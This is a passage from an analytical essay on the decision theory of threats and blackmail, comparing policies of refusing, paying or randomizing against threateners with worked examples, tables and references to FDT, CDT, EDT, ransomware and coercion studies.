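The clause has to cover other agents too, because a threatener can delegate. Suppose a blackmailer has evidence against a politician that would ruin them both, so she can't credibly threaten to publish it. She sells it to the politician's rival, who would gladly publish it, and the rival offers to keep quiet if the politician withdraws from the race. The blackmailer chose a buyer who wanted to publish because she expected the politician to give way, even though each step looks like an ordinary trade and the rival really would publish without a deal. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*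 describes the extreme case, an agent whose only aim is to make you worse off, and says it must be either a minion that something else sent or a natural feature of a hostile world. In reply, Samin compares a player with fixed behaviour to a boulder. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggests that even FDT agents would step aside for a boulder if doing so had no effect on how many others came at them, and that they probably wouldn't regard it as threatening them.

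The amended definition depends on history, which the target usually can't see. An Alice who was born enjoying other people's losses behaves exactly like one who paid for the operation, but the definition treats the first as offering to give up a pleasure for $1,000 and the second as making a threat.

It is also unclear how far back to look. Anger may have evolved partly because it makes threats believable, but there were no earlier preferences to judge that result against. The second player in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues didn't choose to have a temper. If he punishes a grab because he is furious, he does what he wants at the time, and his earlier warning may have been sincere. A father who raises his children to avenge every insult, so that nobody will dare to insult the family, is a harder case. The father had a purpose, but his children simply have the preferences he gave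 them.

The clause also applies to agents who refuse to give in. Pruss's agent makes giving in more painful to himself so that blackmailers will leave him alone, and an engineer might build Schwarz's vengeful pride into an agent for the same reason. By their original preferences, both would lose by refusing, and both have arranged to refuse in order to change what other people do.

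## Whether the threat depended on the target's policy

Even when a demand is clearly a threat, refusing it may not help. Bob's policy of refusing protects him only from people who, like Alice, don't threaten those who would refuse. So the advice to refuse needs a dependence condition: the threatener would not have made the threat if the target's policy had been to refuse.

The condition is about the policy, so it can hold even when nothing the target does now will make the threat go away. It can also hold to a degree, if refusing makes a threat less likely without ruling it out. A refuser loses *h* whenever a threat arrives and a payer loses *d*, so refusing is the better policy when

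(chance that a refuser gets the threat) / (chance that a payer gets it) < *d*/*h*.

The left-hand side doesn't have to be tiny. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an AI system that trades on the stock market and a researcher who has its source code. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once she deploys it, only a payment of $100 million within a day can stop it. If we take the loss as exactly $150 million, *d*/*h* is two-thirds. If she deploys the virus against everyone who would pay, the system should refuse as long as she would deploy it against fewer than two-thirds of refusers. In the paper, she predicts the system's response perfectly, so she would never deploy it against a refuser.

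### What the threatener responds to

The condition "if the target's policy had been to refuse" is ambiguous because it leaves open what else would have been different, which depends on what the threatener knew.

Alice may have predicted Bob himself, by studying him closely or running a copy of him. In that case his policy protects him even if he has no reputation and will never meet another threatener. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between such a prediction and the choice it predicts "subjunctive dependence". They compare it to two calculators doing the same sum. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on the same arithmetic.

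Alice may instead know only Bob's record. A policy he adopted privately this morning then can't help him today, but refusing today could prevent later threats. Refusing would cause this benefit, so a CDT agent would count it too. Refusing a committed threat costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, so refusing is worthwhile if it saves him from more than nine later demands for $1,000. Announcing the policy may not help much. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, targets want to look like refusers whatever their real policy is, so a threatener should believe the announcement only to the extent that it would be hard to fake.

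Or Alice may know nothing about Bob and go by how people usually behave, like the woman with the glass, who had never met the teller. Suppose Alice can threaten any of the 10,000 people in a town, 40% of whom would pay. She expects to make $100 from each threat (0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $500). If Bob switches from paying to refusing, her average falls to $99.85 and she carries on. She would stop only if the share of payers fell below a third, which would require 667 of them to switch. Bob can't deter her alone, and each of the townspeople would prefer the others to do the refusing.

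Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem about voting. Ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten do. If they are all CDT agents and know it, they stay home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote. FDT agents vote, because each sees that the others are reasoning the same way and will reach the same answer. By this argument, Bob should refuse if at least 666 other payers decide as he does.

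The 667 townspeople probably don't share a whole decision procedure. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a post about conflict between advanced AI systems, argues that even agents who accept the same decision theory may not share one, because they may model the situation differently or find different evidence important. Most of the townspeople have never heard of decision theory, so they seem even less likely to share a procedure. They would do better with an enforceable agreement not to pay.

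People can also easily mistake a correlation for dependence. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Similarly, suppose extortionists work only near a city's harbour, where shopkeepers usually pay, and not uptown, where shopkeepers usually refuse. A survey would find that refusers get few threats. But if the extortionists chose the harbour for its easy escape routes, a harbour shopkeeper who started refusing would get as many threats as before.

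### The share of threateners who don't respond

A target usually doesn't know what kind of threatener he will meet. Suppose he meets one would-be threatener, drawn at random. A share *u* of them are unresponsive, meaning they threaten him whatever his policy is. The rest threaten only people who would pay. Assume that both kinds carry out their threats if the target refuses and leave him alone if he pays.

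A target who pays gets a threat from everyone and loses *d*. A target who refuses gets one only from the unresponsive threateners, and loses *uh* on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy when *uh* < *d*, or

*u* < *d*/*h*.

For Bob, the threshold is 1,000/10,000, or 10%. If one in twenty would-be threateners is unresponsive, refusing costs him $500 on average, while paying costs $1,000. If one in five is unresponsive, refusing costs him $2,000 on average.

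This is the same threshold as for the error rate in Mechanical Blackmail, but a threatener can be unresponsive without having made a mistake. She may not have looked into Bob's policy, or she may enjoy carrying out threats. The result also depends on what the other threateners respond to. If every threatener goes by how people in general behave, none of them responds to Bob's own policy, and his *u* is close to 1.

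If the unresponsive threateners carry out only some of their threats, the threshold rises. When they carry out half, Bob's expected loss from refusing is *uh*/2, and he should refuse as long as *u* is below 20%.

Bob can reduce his expected loss by giving in with a limited probability instead of always refusing. If the threateners who respond to his policy are like Alice, paying 30% of the time deters them just as well as refusing does, and it lowers the average cost of a threat that arrives anyway from $10,000 to $7,300.

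| Unresponsive share *u* | Always refuse | Pay 30% of the time | Always pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $365 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $730 | $1,000 |
| 12% | $1,200 | $876 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $1,460 | $1,000 |

Paying 30% of the time beats always paying when *u* is below 13.7%. Randomizing raises the threshold much more in Mechanical Blackmail, from 0.1% for a target who always refuses to about 9.1% for one who pays 99% of the time. A target who doubts that threateners consider his policy therefore has a strong reason to randomize, if he knows enough about their costs to work out the limit.

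In the model, *u* is fixed, but threateners may have reason to make themselves unresponsive. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns targets not to assume that the other side will choose its policy in response to theirs, since the targets are themselves trying not to respond to the other side's policy.

### When a refuser gets a threat anyway

Suppose that *u* is 5%, and that Bob has a policy of refusing, which every threatener can see. If someone threatens him anyway, that person must be unresponsive, because a responsive threatener would have left him alone. The threat raises Bob's probability that the person is unresponsive from 5% to 100%. If responsive threateners misjudge a refuser 1% of the time, it rises only to 84%.

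Bob seems to have a good reason to pay, since his policy was never going to stop this person and paying would save him $9,000. He could refuse threats in general but make an exception for threateners who are almost certainly unresponsive.

Every threat would qualify for the exception. If the only evidence that a threatener is unresponsive is that she threatened a refuser, then Bob will have that evidence whenever anyone threatens him, and he will always pay. Responsive threateners can predict this, so they threaten him too, and his average loss is $1,000 instead of $500. The threat was good evidence that the threatener was unresponsive only because Bob was going to refuse it.

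So Bob shouldn't compare the 84% with the 10% threshold, because *u* in the formula is the share of unresponsive people among everyone who might threaten him, not among those who threaten a known refuser.

Parfit's man with the coconut is in Bob's position. The woman with the bomb can see that he ignores threats, so when she threatens him, he can tell that she has had a lapse. The calculation explains why he wouldn't have been safe from her if he had planned to give in after lapses, but Parfit would still not accept that the refusal was rational. The man also can't defend himself by saying that his disposition is now too strong to overcome, because Parfit holds that we could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if nothing but our own desires or dispositions stopped us. Bank staff with a time-locked vault have no such choice, because they can't open it.

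#### Evidence that doesn't come from the threat

An exception can work if Bob has some other way to recognize unresponsive threateners. Suppose the unresponsive 5% all belong to one gang, which threatens everybody and marks its letters with a seal. Bob can pay when he sees the seal and refuse otherwise. Responsive threateners still leave him alone, and his average loss falls from $500 to $50.

If others can forge the seal, they will, since it gets them $1,000. Paying whenever he sees the seal then costs Bob $1,000 for each forger he meets, as well as for each gang member. This is still better than always refusing if forgers make up less than 45% of all would-be threateners, or nine for every gang member. At that limit, gang members are 10% of the people who could send a sealed letter, which is the same threshold as before.

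Pruss's self-punishing agent needs evidence of this kind because he has committed to punishing himself only for giving in to threats that depended on his policy. If he enforces the commitment with a robot that can investigate blackmailers, he refuses those who respond to his policy and pays the rest. But if the robot concludes that anyone who threatens him must be unresponsive, it will never punish him, and the commitment is worthless.

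#### Learning that the estimate was wrong

Bob could also be wrong about *u*. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that *u* is 5% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. His average estimate is 9.5%, so he should refuse, but only just. If he then gets a threat, the higher figure becomes slightly more likely than the lower one, and his estimate for the next person he meets rises to 29%.

A policy chosen in advance can allow for this. Bob could refuse until he gets a threat and pay from then on. If he meets two would-be threateners and could lose $10,000 each time, this policy costs him $1,723 on average, compared with $1,900 for always refusing and $2,000 for always paying. Yudkowsky makes the general point in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post about how far updateless reasoning would help advanced AI systems bargain. He says an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid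 learning things, because it reacts to new information the way its past self would have wanted.

However, a policy that responds to evidence also gives threateners a reason to create that evidence. If Alice expects to meet Bob twice, she can lose $500 by carrying out her first threat and then collect $1,000 with her second. She would have left him alone if he always refused. Paying after a threat has been carried out is safer when Bob meets a different stranger each time, because nobody gains by carrying out a threat that only leads him to pay someone else.

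*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes this as a trade-off. Letting your actions depend on what you learn helps you respond well, but others can exploit that dependence. It argues that no rule can determine which information to use without relying on the agent's prior beliefs, which may be badly wrong if the agent has thought about the problem for only a few seconds. This is a serious problem for a policy of refusing everything, because if Bob's *u* is really 50%, the policy costs him $5,000 each time he meets a would-be threatener, and he can find this out only by letting the threats he receives change his mind.

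### XOR Blackmail

In the cases so far, paying would prevent the harm. But in the termite letter case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against evidential decision theory (EDT), the harm doesn't depend on what the target does. They call this case XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of these is true".

Soares and Fallenstein gave the original version, in which the target is again an AI system that trades on the stock market. The system has heard a rumour of a scandal that would force the head of a company to resign and cost the system $150 million. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%. An honest researcher who can predict perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't, she sends it a message asking for $100 million. She explains all this in the message, but doesn't say which of the two is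 true.

| Policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no message, loses $150 million | message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | message, loses $150 million | no message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The policy determines when the message arrives, but not whether there is a scandal. By paying, the system ensures that the message comes only when there is no scandal, and this costs it nearly $100 million.

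As with the termite letter, an EDT agent pays, while CDT and FDT agents refuse. But CDT and FDT agents differ in what they imagine would follow from paying. Yudkowsky and Soares show this in the termite version by asking an agent who has refused what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent says that the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and she would have lost another $1,000, which implies that a perfect predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent says that the letter wouldn't have come.

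When a refuser gets the message, her estimate of the chance of a scandal rises from 0.4% to 100%, but she isn't tempted to pay, because paying can't undo a scandal. Bob is tempted to pay when he learns that his threatener is unresponsive, because paying $1,000 would still save him $10,000.

In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky thinks "blackmail" is the wrong word for the termite letter because people don't normally use it for a case like this. He has the sender state that he didn't put the termites there, and the sender isn't threatening to do anything. The example shows that a policy on threats can't be tested only by asking whether refusing would have kept the letter away, since refusing brings the letter when there are termites. The target also has to ask whether the harm depends on the payment.

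### Stones, boulders and messengers

A boulder rolling towards a car is completely unresponsive. It would have come down the hill whatever the driver's policy was, so *u* is 1 and he should swerve. The same goes for a charging animal that can't reason about how drivers behave.

Samin's advice about the stone with "Threat" written on it seemed to imply otherwise, because he also recommends refusing if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs. A commenter pointed out that a driver knows nothing about a boulder's payoffs, and would be crushed if he followed this advice. Samin answered that his stone belonged to a game where the payoffs are known. For real boulders, he said you should swerve for a natural one, but not for one that somebody created, or turned into, because they expected people to swerve, even if they weren't thinking of you in particular.

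The commenter's deeper worry was that this rewards disguise. If drivers swerve for nature, people who want the road to themselves will try to look like part of nature, or will avoid thinking about how drivers respond. In an example from Schelling, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then looks like someone who might do it. But if householders pay only men with bloodshot eyes, a calm man who wants $10 has a reason to make his own eyes bloodshot.

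Samin replies that if some way of deciding encourages others to become boulders, you can simply not decide that way. This is right when the driver can tell natural boulders from disguised ones. When he can't, he has to weigh the two kinds against each other. Take the payoffs from Chicken, where a driver loses 1 by swerving and 100 by crashing, and suppose that people stay off the road if they would gain nothing by disguising themselves. A driver who always swerves meets both kinds of boulder and loses 1 each time, while a driver who never swerves meets only the natural ones but loses 100 each time. Always swerving is therefore better unless disguised boulders outnumber natural ones by more than 99 to 1.

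He can improve on both policies by swerving 95% of the time, which is just enough to make disguise unprofitable. He then loses an average of 5.95 for each natural boulder. This policy beats always swerving once there are about five disguised boulders for every natural one. Samin suggests something similar for people who can turn into animals. If you can't tell them from real animals, you can sometimes use a tranquillizer gun instead of getting out of the way.

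Another commenter proposed asking whether any agent stands to benefit if you give in. If so, you are dealing with that agent, whatever it has sent or turned itself into. This test is useful but slightly too broad. A tow truck owner benefits when a driver swerves into a ditch to avoid a natural boulder, but that doesn't make the boulder a threat. A boulder is a threat only if somebody sent it because they expected to benefit.

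This test works well for messengers. Schelling describes negotiators whose instructions are hard or impossible to change. A principal can send an offer by messenger just before a deadline, from too far away to receive a reply in time. Arguing with the messenger is useless because he can't change the offer. But the principal sent him with those instructions expecting the target to give in. The target should therefore apply the dependence condition to the principal. If the principal would have sent a better offer to someone known to refuse bad ones, refusing is still worth considering.

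Customer service staff are a more familiar example. A company may instruct its staff to turn away complaining customers and never to escalate a call. One customer's firmness won't get a refund from an employee who has no authority to give one, and head office will probably never hear about it. But the company chose those instructions because most customers give up, and it could change them if enough of them persisted.

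## Estimating what carrying out the threat costs the threatener

Targets of threats usually have to guess what carrying out the threat would cost the threatener, just as a customer who is sure that head office would respond to persistence still has to guess what it costs the company to turn him away. In pure extortion, a target can give in with a probability of up to *c*/(*g* + *c*) without making threats profitable, where *g* is the threatener's gain if the target gives in and *c* is her cost of carrying out the threat. She more or less reveals *g* by making the demand, but she has no reason to be honest about *c*.

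Suppose someone demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to destroy his $10,000, as Alice did. Bob believes *c*, the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat, is $1,000, so he gives in just under half the time. If *c* is actually $250, threatening him earns about $375 on average (0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $250), so his policy attracts threats. If *c* is actually $4,000, threatening him loses about $1,500 on average, and he could have given in up to 80% of the time without making threats profitable.

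Overestimating *c* does far more damage than underestimating it. Suppose 10% of would-be threateners are unresponsive, and the rest all have the same *c* and threaten Bob only if they gain by it. The last two columns show Bob's average loss per would-be threatener he meets.

| Real *c* | Limit on *p* | Average result of threatening Bob | Bob's loss if he gives in just under 50% of the time | Bob's loss if he stays just under the real limit |
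|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 20% | +$375 | $5,500 | $820 |
| $1,000 | 50% | about $0 | $550 | $550 |
| $4,000 | 80% | −$1,500 | $550 | $280 |

If Bob has to guess *c*, he should guess low. If he overestimates it, everyone threatens him, which costs him $4,680. Underestimating it only makes him refuse the unresponsive threateners more often than he needs to, which costs him $270.

### What belongs in *c*

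Alice's $500 is the simplest kind of execution cost, the money or effort it takes to inflict the harm. This is often tiny; publishing an embarrassing photograph, for example, takes a minute.

Retaliation can matter much more. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, if Alice is certain that Bob would press his own button in response, her *c* rises from $500 to $2,500, and the limit on *p* rises from 33% to 71%. If she puts the chance at one half, *c* is $1,500 and the limit is 60%.

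Carrying out a threat can also end a profitable relationship. If Alice makes $1,000 a year doing business with Bob, and ruining him would end that business, three years of lost profit add $3,000 to *c*, more than Bob's button adds. Other people may also refuse to deal with her once they hear what she did. Legal risk also belongs in *c*, to the extent that the punishment for carrying out the threat exceeds the punishment for making it.

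Reputation can also make carrying out a threat profitable. Suppose Alice plans to threaten ten more people, and pressing the button this once would make each of them 5 percentage points more likely to pay. Each later threat is then worth $75 more to her, because she gets $50 in extra payments and avoids $25 in button presses. The total of $750 is more than the $500 she spends, so *c* is −$250. She gains by carrying out the threat, so Bob can't deter her even by always refusing. But pressing the button would earn her nothing if all the later targets were known to refuse whatever she did.

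*Factors of extortion scenarios* guesses that the effects on reputation are usually bad for the threatener, but considers this far from clear. These effects can also depend on the target. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, studied criminals who lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish stolen data. Law enforcement officers told them that some groups publish data only from large organisations, to become known for attacking prominent victims. For a group like this, *c* is lower when the victim is large.

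### The cost of making the threat

The cost of making a threat, *k*, is separate from *c*, which should include only what carrying out the threat adds. With *k* included, the bound is

*p* < (*b* + *c* + *k*)/(*g* + *c*).

The extra term appears only in the numerator because the threatener pays *k* even when the threat succeeds. For the same reason, a dollar of *k* deters her slightly more than a dollar of *c*. If *g* is $1,000, Bob can give in up to 20% of the time when *c* is $250 and *k* is zero, and up to 25% of the time when *k* is $250 and *c* is zero.

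A single risk can add to both *k* and *c*. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts a kidnapping game by the economist Reinhard Selten to ransomware. In its model, the police are equally likely to catch the criminal whatever he does, but he is punished more harshly if he has destroyed the files than if he has released them. Suppose the chance of being caught is 5%, and the two punishments are as bad for him as losing $10,000 and $4,000. He risks the $4,000 whatever he does, which adds $200 to *k*. Destroying the files puts another $6,000 at risk, which adds $300 to *c*. In the model he also loses the ransom if he is caught, which reduces a gain of $1,000 to $950 on average. If he has no other costs, the limit on *p* is (300 + 200)/(950 + 300), or 40%.

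The two costs also affect the threat's credibility differently. The threatener has already incurred *k* by the time the target chooses, so *k* gives her no reason to back down if the target refuses. A high *c* makes the threat less credible because she can avoid that cost by backing down, unless she has committed herself to carrying out the threat.

Targets can increase *k* by punishing threateners, either for carrying out a threat or just for making one. If Bob can make Alice lose another $500 for pressing the button, his limit rises from 33% to 50%. If he can instead make her lose $500 for threatening him at all, it rises to 67%. But he would then have to punish her even after he had paid, when she might still be able to press the button.

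*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that threateners may respond to a high *k* by demanding more. Suppose *c* is $250 and Bob gives in to every demand 20% of the time. Without *k*, a threatener breaks even by demanding $1,000. A *k* of $100 would make that demand unprofitable, but she could still make money by demanding more than $1,500. Bob therefore has to lower *p* as the demand rises. For a demand of $2,000, his limit would be about 16%.

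### Looking ruthless and looking vulnerable

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that there is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer to war. One of his two main explanations for why rational states still fight is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The usual assumption is that they exaggerate their resolve, and Sechser writes in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that leaders do this to get better offers. A threatener has the same incentive if her target, like Ellsberg's, gives in when the threat seems likely enough to be carried out. She wants him to think that carrying it out would cost her very little.

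Against a target who limits *p*, she does better if he overestimates *c*. If her *c* is $250 but Bob thinks it is $4,000, he gives in about 80% of the time instead of 20%, and she makes an average of $750 per threat. She does best to claim that carrying out the threat would ruin her but that she can no longer stop it. This claim is true for the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, who therefore loses on average even when she threatens a target who pays 99% of the time. A liar who told that target the same story but had nothing to lose would make an average of $990 per threat.

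Even if a threatener really would lose little by carrying out the threat, the target must also believe that paying will prevent the harm. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a paper about disputes between states, argues that greater power makes threats more credible but promises of restraint less credible. Having little to lose by carrying out a threat probably has a similar effect. If Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice will press the button even after he pays, paying costs him $1,450 on average instead of $1,000. By Ellsberg's test, he should then pay only if he thinks she is more than 14.5% likely to punish a refusal, rather than 10%.

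Political scientists disagree about whether cheap force makes threats more credible. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made force so cheap for the United States that threatening to use it no longer shows determination. She finds that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. In his review, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser asks why anyone would doubt that a country will do something that costs it so little. He thinks the 2011 threat against Libya failed because a ground war was still too expensive, and Qaddafi knew the United States wouldn't fight one.

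Sechser also notes that the figures come from only 19 cases, and he doubts three of the Cold War successes. One was a nuclear threat against China in 1953, and there is no evidence that it reached Chinese officials. Counting all three as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27%, so the record doesn't show that costly threats work better, and there are too few cases to show that they work worse.

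Part of the disagreement may come from treating two kinds of cost as one. The cost of sending a fleet before the target has answered belongs in *k*, and paying it shows determination because a bluffer would rather not. A high *c* shows determination only if the threatener can't back down, since otherwise a bluffer can threaten an expensive war as easily as a cheap one.

### Learning *c* from the threatener

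Bob could try to infer *c* from threateners' behaviour, but they can distort that too. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) study games in which a leader commits to a strategy, as a target does by announcing *p*, and a follower sees it and responds. They point out that the usual methods for dealing with a follower whose payoffs are unknown assume that he behaves honestly.

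In its main example, a ranger can patrol only one of two areas, and a poacher chooses one to raid. One kind of poacher gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and only 1/3 from area 2, while another kind gains 1 from either. Both lose 1 if they meet the ranger. Against a poacher of the first kind, she should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, and he then averages zero. But if he behaves like the second kind, she divides her time equally, and he averages 1 by raiding area 1.

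She can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more often whenever she seems to be facing the second kind. A real poacher of that kind then prefers area 2. An impostor has to go there too to keep up the pretence, which leaves him worse off.

A follower can gain a lot by deceiving the leader about his preferences. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that a follower can always work out which false preferences would serve him best, or very nearly best. In the paper's simplest example, the leader must concede just enough to match the follower's alternative. If that alternative is worth 0.01 but the follower behaves as though it were worth almost 1, he gets a concession worth almost 1.

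A threatener would find it harder to keep pretending that her *c* is high. Suppose Bob starts by giving in to 20% of threats and gradually raises that rate until threats start to arrive. Someone whose *c* is $250 but who is pretending it is $4,000 should wait until the rate is almost 80%. But someone whose *c* really was $4,000 still wouldn't threaten him then, so her first threat reveals the pretense. She can avoid detection for longer if Bob mistakes her for one of the unresponsive threateners, whom he expects to hear from anyway. He therefore has to keep track of how many threats he gets and lower *p* if there are too many.

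Asking threateners about their costs would be useless, because they would all rather face a target who gives in 80% of the time. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove a related result about two states that don't know each other's costs of fighting but do know who is likely to win. Their proof covers every bargaining procedure in which either side can resort to force. Some procedures avoid war completely, but in all of them each side's average settlement equals its chance of winning, whatever its costs. A procedure that gave better terms to states with low costs would always carry some risk of war.

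Applied to Alice, this would mean paying her nothing, since she wins nothing by pressing the button. But states in the model fight only if they prefer fighting to the settlement on offer, so the result doesn't cover a threatener who has committed herself to an act she would rather avoid.

### One policy for threateners with different costs

If Bob can't tell each threatener's *c*, he must use one *p* for all of them. Threatening him for a demand of *g* is profitable when *c* is less than *pg*/(1 − *p*). With *g* at $1,000, that limit is $250 if he gives in 20% of the time and $4,000 if he gives in 80% of the time. His average loss per potential threatener is the share who threaten him multiplied by his average loss per threat, which is *pd* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

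Suppose 10% of would-be threateners are unresponsive, 45% have a *c* of $250 and 45% have a *c* of $4,000. If Bob gives in just under 20% of the time, only the unresponsive ones threaten him. Each threat costs him $8,200 on average, so he loses $820 per would-be threatener. If he gives in just under 80% of the time, each threat costs him $2,800 on average, but 55% of would-be threateners threaten him, so he loses $1,540 per would-be threatener. The last column gives the same calculation for a population in which 5% have a *c* of $250 and 85% have a *c* of $4,000.

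| How often Bob gives in | Who threatens him | Loss with shares of 10%, 45%, 45% | Loss with shares of 10%, 5%, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | unresponsive | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Just under 20% | unresponsive | $820 | $820 |
| 50% | unresponsive and low-cost | $3,025 | $825 |
| Just under 80% | unresponsive and low-cost | $1,540 | $420 |
| Always | everyone | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy therefore depends on how common low-cost threateners are. If 10% of threateners are unresponsive, giving in 80% of the time is better than giving in 20% of the time, as long as low-cost threateners make up less than about 19% of all threateners.

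Calculating the limit from the average *c* would be a mistake. In the first population, the average among responsive threateners is $2,125, which gives a limit of 68%. Giving in that often costs Bob about $2,130, more than twice as much as always paying, because the low-cost threateners already threaten him at that limit and he refuses about a third of the time.

A coercer in Sechser's model has the same kind of choice. It doesn't know whether its target is tough or weak, so it demands either the most that a tough target would accept or the most that a weak one would. A tough target would refuse any demand in between, and a weak one would have given more.

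In the model, the size of a demand may also be a clue to *c*. Suppose a weak target would lose 0.4 of the value of what they are fighting over in a war, and a tough one 0.1. A coercer who would lose 0.2 by fighting risks the larger demand if the chance of meeting a tough target is below 50%. A coercer who would lose only 0.05 risks it if that chance is below 67%. Large demands are therefore more likely to come from coercers who would lose little by fighting. If this is true of Bob's threateners too, a large demand gives him two reasons to lower *p*, because it raises *g* and is evidence that *c* is low.

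### Refusing when you know nothing

Samin advises refusing if you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs. If you know something about them, he allows giving in with a probability low enough that you can be certain it doesn't encourage the threat.

There is a good case for this when *c* might be close to zero. In the example above, giving in 20% of the time is safe only because no responsive threatener has a *c* below $250. Suppose instead that *c* is spread evenly between zero and $5,000 among the 90% of threateners who respond to Bob's policy. Always refusing still costs him $1,000 on average. Giving in 10% of the time costs him $1,092, because the extra threats it attracts cost him more than he saves by sometimes paying. Giving in half the time costs him $1,540. The only other policy that costs him as little as always refusing is always paying.

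But someone who knows nothing about the payoffs probably doesn't know how many threateners are unresponsive either. Always refusing is better for Bob than always paying only if fewer than 10% of threateners are unresponsive, so he needs some reason to believe this before he refuses because he doesn't know the payoffs.

Insisting on certainty can also be expensive. To be certain that he isn't rewarding anyone in the second population, Bob has to give in less than 20% of the time, because 5% of that population has low costs. He loses $820 that way, almost twice the $420 he would lose by giving in 80% of the time and letting that 5% profit.

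Some people who deal with blackmail rely on rough estimates instead. They guess how much the threatener could gain and look for a response that would leave her worse off by at least that much. They might tell her acquaintances what she is doing, or be ready to spend so much on a legal fight that she loses money overall. In effect, they raise *c* or *k* instead of trying to find its value.

Sceptics reply that the target can't see the threatener's accounts. If her lawyers are paid only a share of any payout, a long legal fight may cost her almost nothing. Damage to someone's reputation is also hard to estimate. And if the target sometimes pays, others may notice only that he pays.

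Bob can deal with much of the uncertainty by assuming a high *g* and a low *c*, since overestimating *c* does more harm than underestimating it. This makes a rough estimate usable, though it is still a matter of judgement. Ellsberg thought the same about the threatener's side. He considered successful blackmail an art that logic alone can't supply, because the payoff estimates are subjective. Onlookers who notice only the payments are harder to deal with.

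## When threatener and target both commit in advance

In most of the calculations so far, Bob chooses a policy and Alice reacts to it. But Alice can also choose a policy in advance, and the extortion game doesn't specify that Bob chooses first.

In a hypothetical city, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. A newly elected mayor with secrets to hide has a hypnotist make him unable to give in to blackmail, and livestreams the session. Everyone who was planning to blackmail him gives up, so every later mayor does the same on the first day in office. Then, on the evening of an election, the local crime boss sends the winner a video of his own session. The hypnotist has made the boss certain to blackmail the new mayor, even if the mayor has been hypnotized not to give in.

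Suppose that if the mayor gives in, he loses 10 and the boss gains 20, and if he refuses, he loses 100 and the boss loses 1. Without the video, the mayor's session would have protected him. With the video already made, the session would only bind him to losing 100 instead of 10, so he does better to cancel it and give in. He could have had the session before the election, but the boss could also have made the video earlier.

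### The symmetry objection

The table gives the boss and the mayor two policies each. The mayor's second policy, the exception that tempted Bob, is to refuse in general but give in to people who would threaten even a refuser.

| | Mayor refuses everyone | Mayor makes the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Boss threatens only people who would pay him | boss 0, mayor 0 | boss 0, mayor 0 |
| Boss threatens everyone | boss −1, mayor −100 | boss +20, mayor −10 |

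If the boss will adapt to the mayor's policy, the mayor should refuse everyone, because the boss will then leave him alone. The same reasoning tells the boss to threaten everyone if the mayor will adapt to the boss's policy, because the mayor will then pay. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches conflict between AI systems, raises this as an objection to *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Each party has to decide whether its strategy should depend on the other's, and the target's reason for ignoring the threatener's strategy applies equally to the threatener.

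The argument is symmetrical, but the stakes are less so. A boss who has to commit without knowing the mayor's policy risks 1 to win 20, so he gains on average if the chance that the mayor gives in is above 1/21, or about 5%. This is the old limit *c*/(*g* + *c*), seen from the threatener's side. Alice's figure is one in three. Refusing helps the mayor only if his policy affects what the boss does. If the boss's choice is already fixed, refusing either makes no difference to the mayor or leaves him 90 worse off.

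### Who gets to go first

The story of the Baron and the Countess was originally a model of what happens when both sides commit in advance. In *The Blackmail Equation*, each loses 100 if their affair comes out, and the Countess can pay the Baron 10 to keep quiet. The Baron considers four tactics and assumes she would recognize whichever one he chose.

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron | Countess |
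|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the affair only if she pays | don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it whatever she does | don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Keep quiet whatever she does | don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she doesn't pay | pay | +10 | −10 |

The Baron chooses the last tactic. It works because the Countess treats his tactic as fixed, as he correctly expects. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron and the Countess can't both hold it, because each would have to adjust to the other's choice while correctly expecting the other to treat their own choice as fixed. The Countess's brother, an archduke, could rescue her by promising to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her, but only if the archduke has the same advantage over the Baron.

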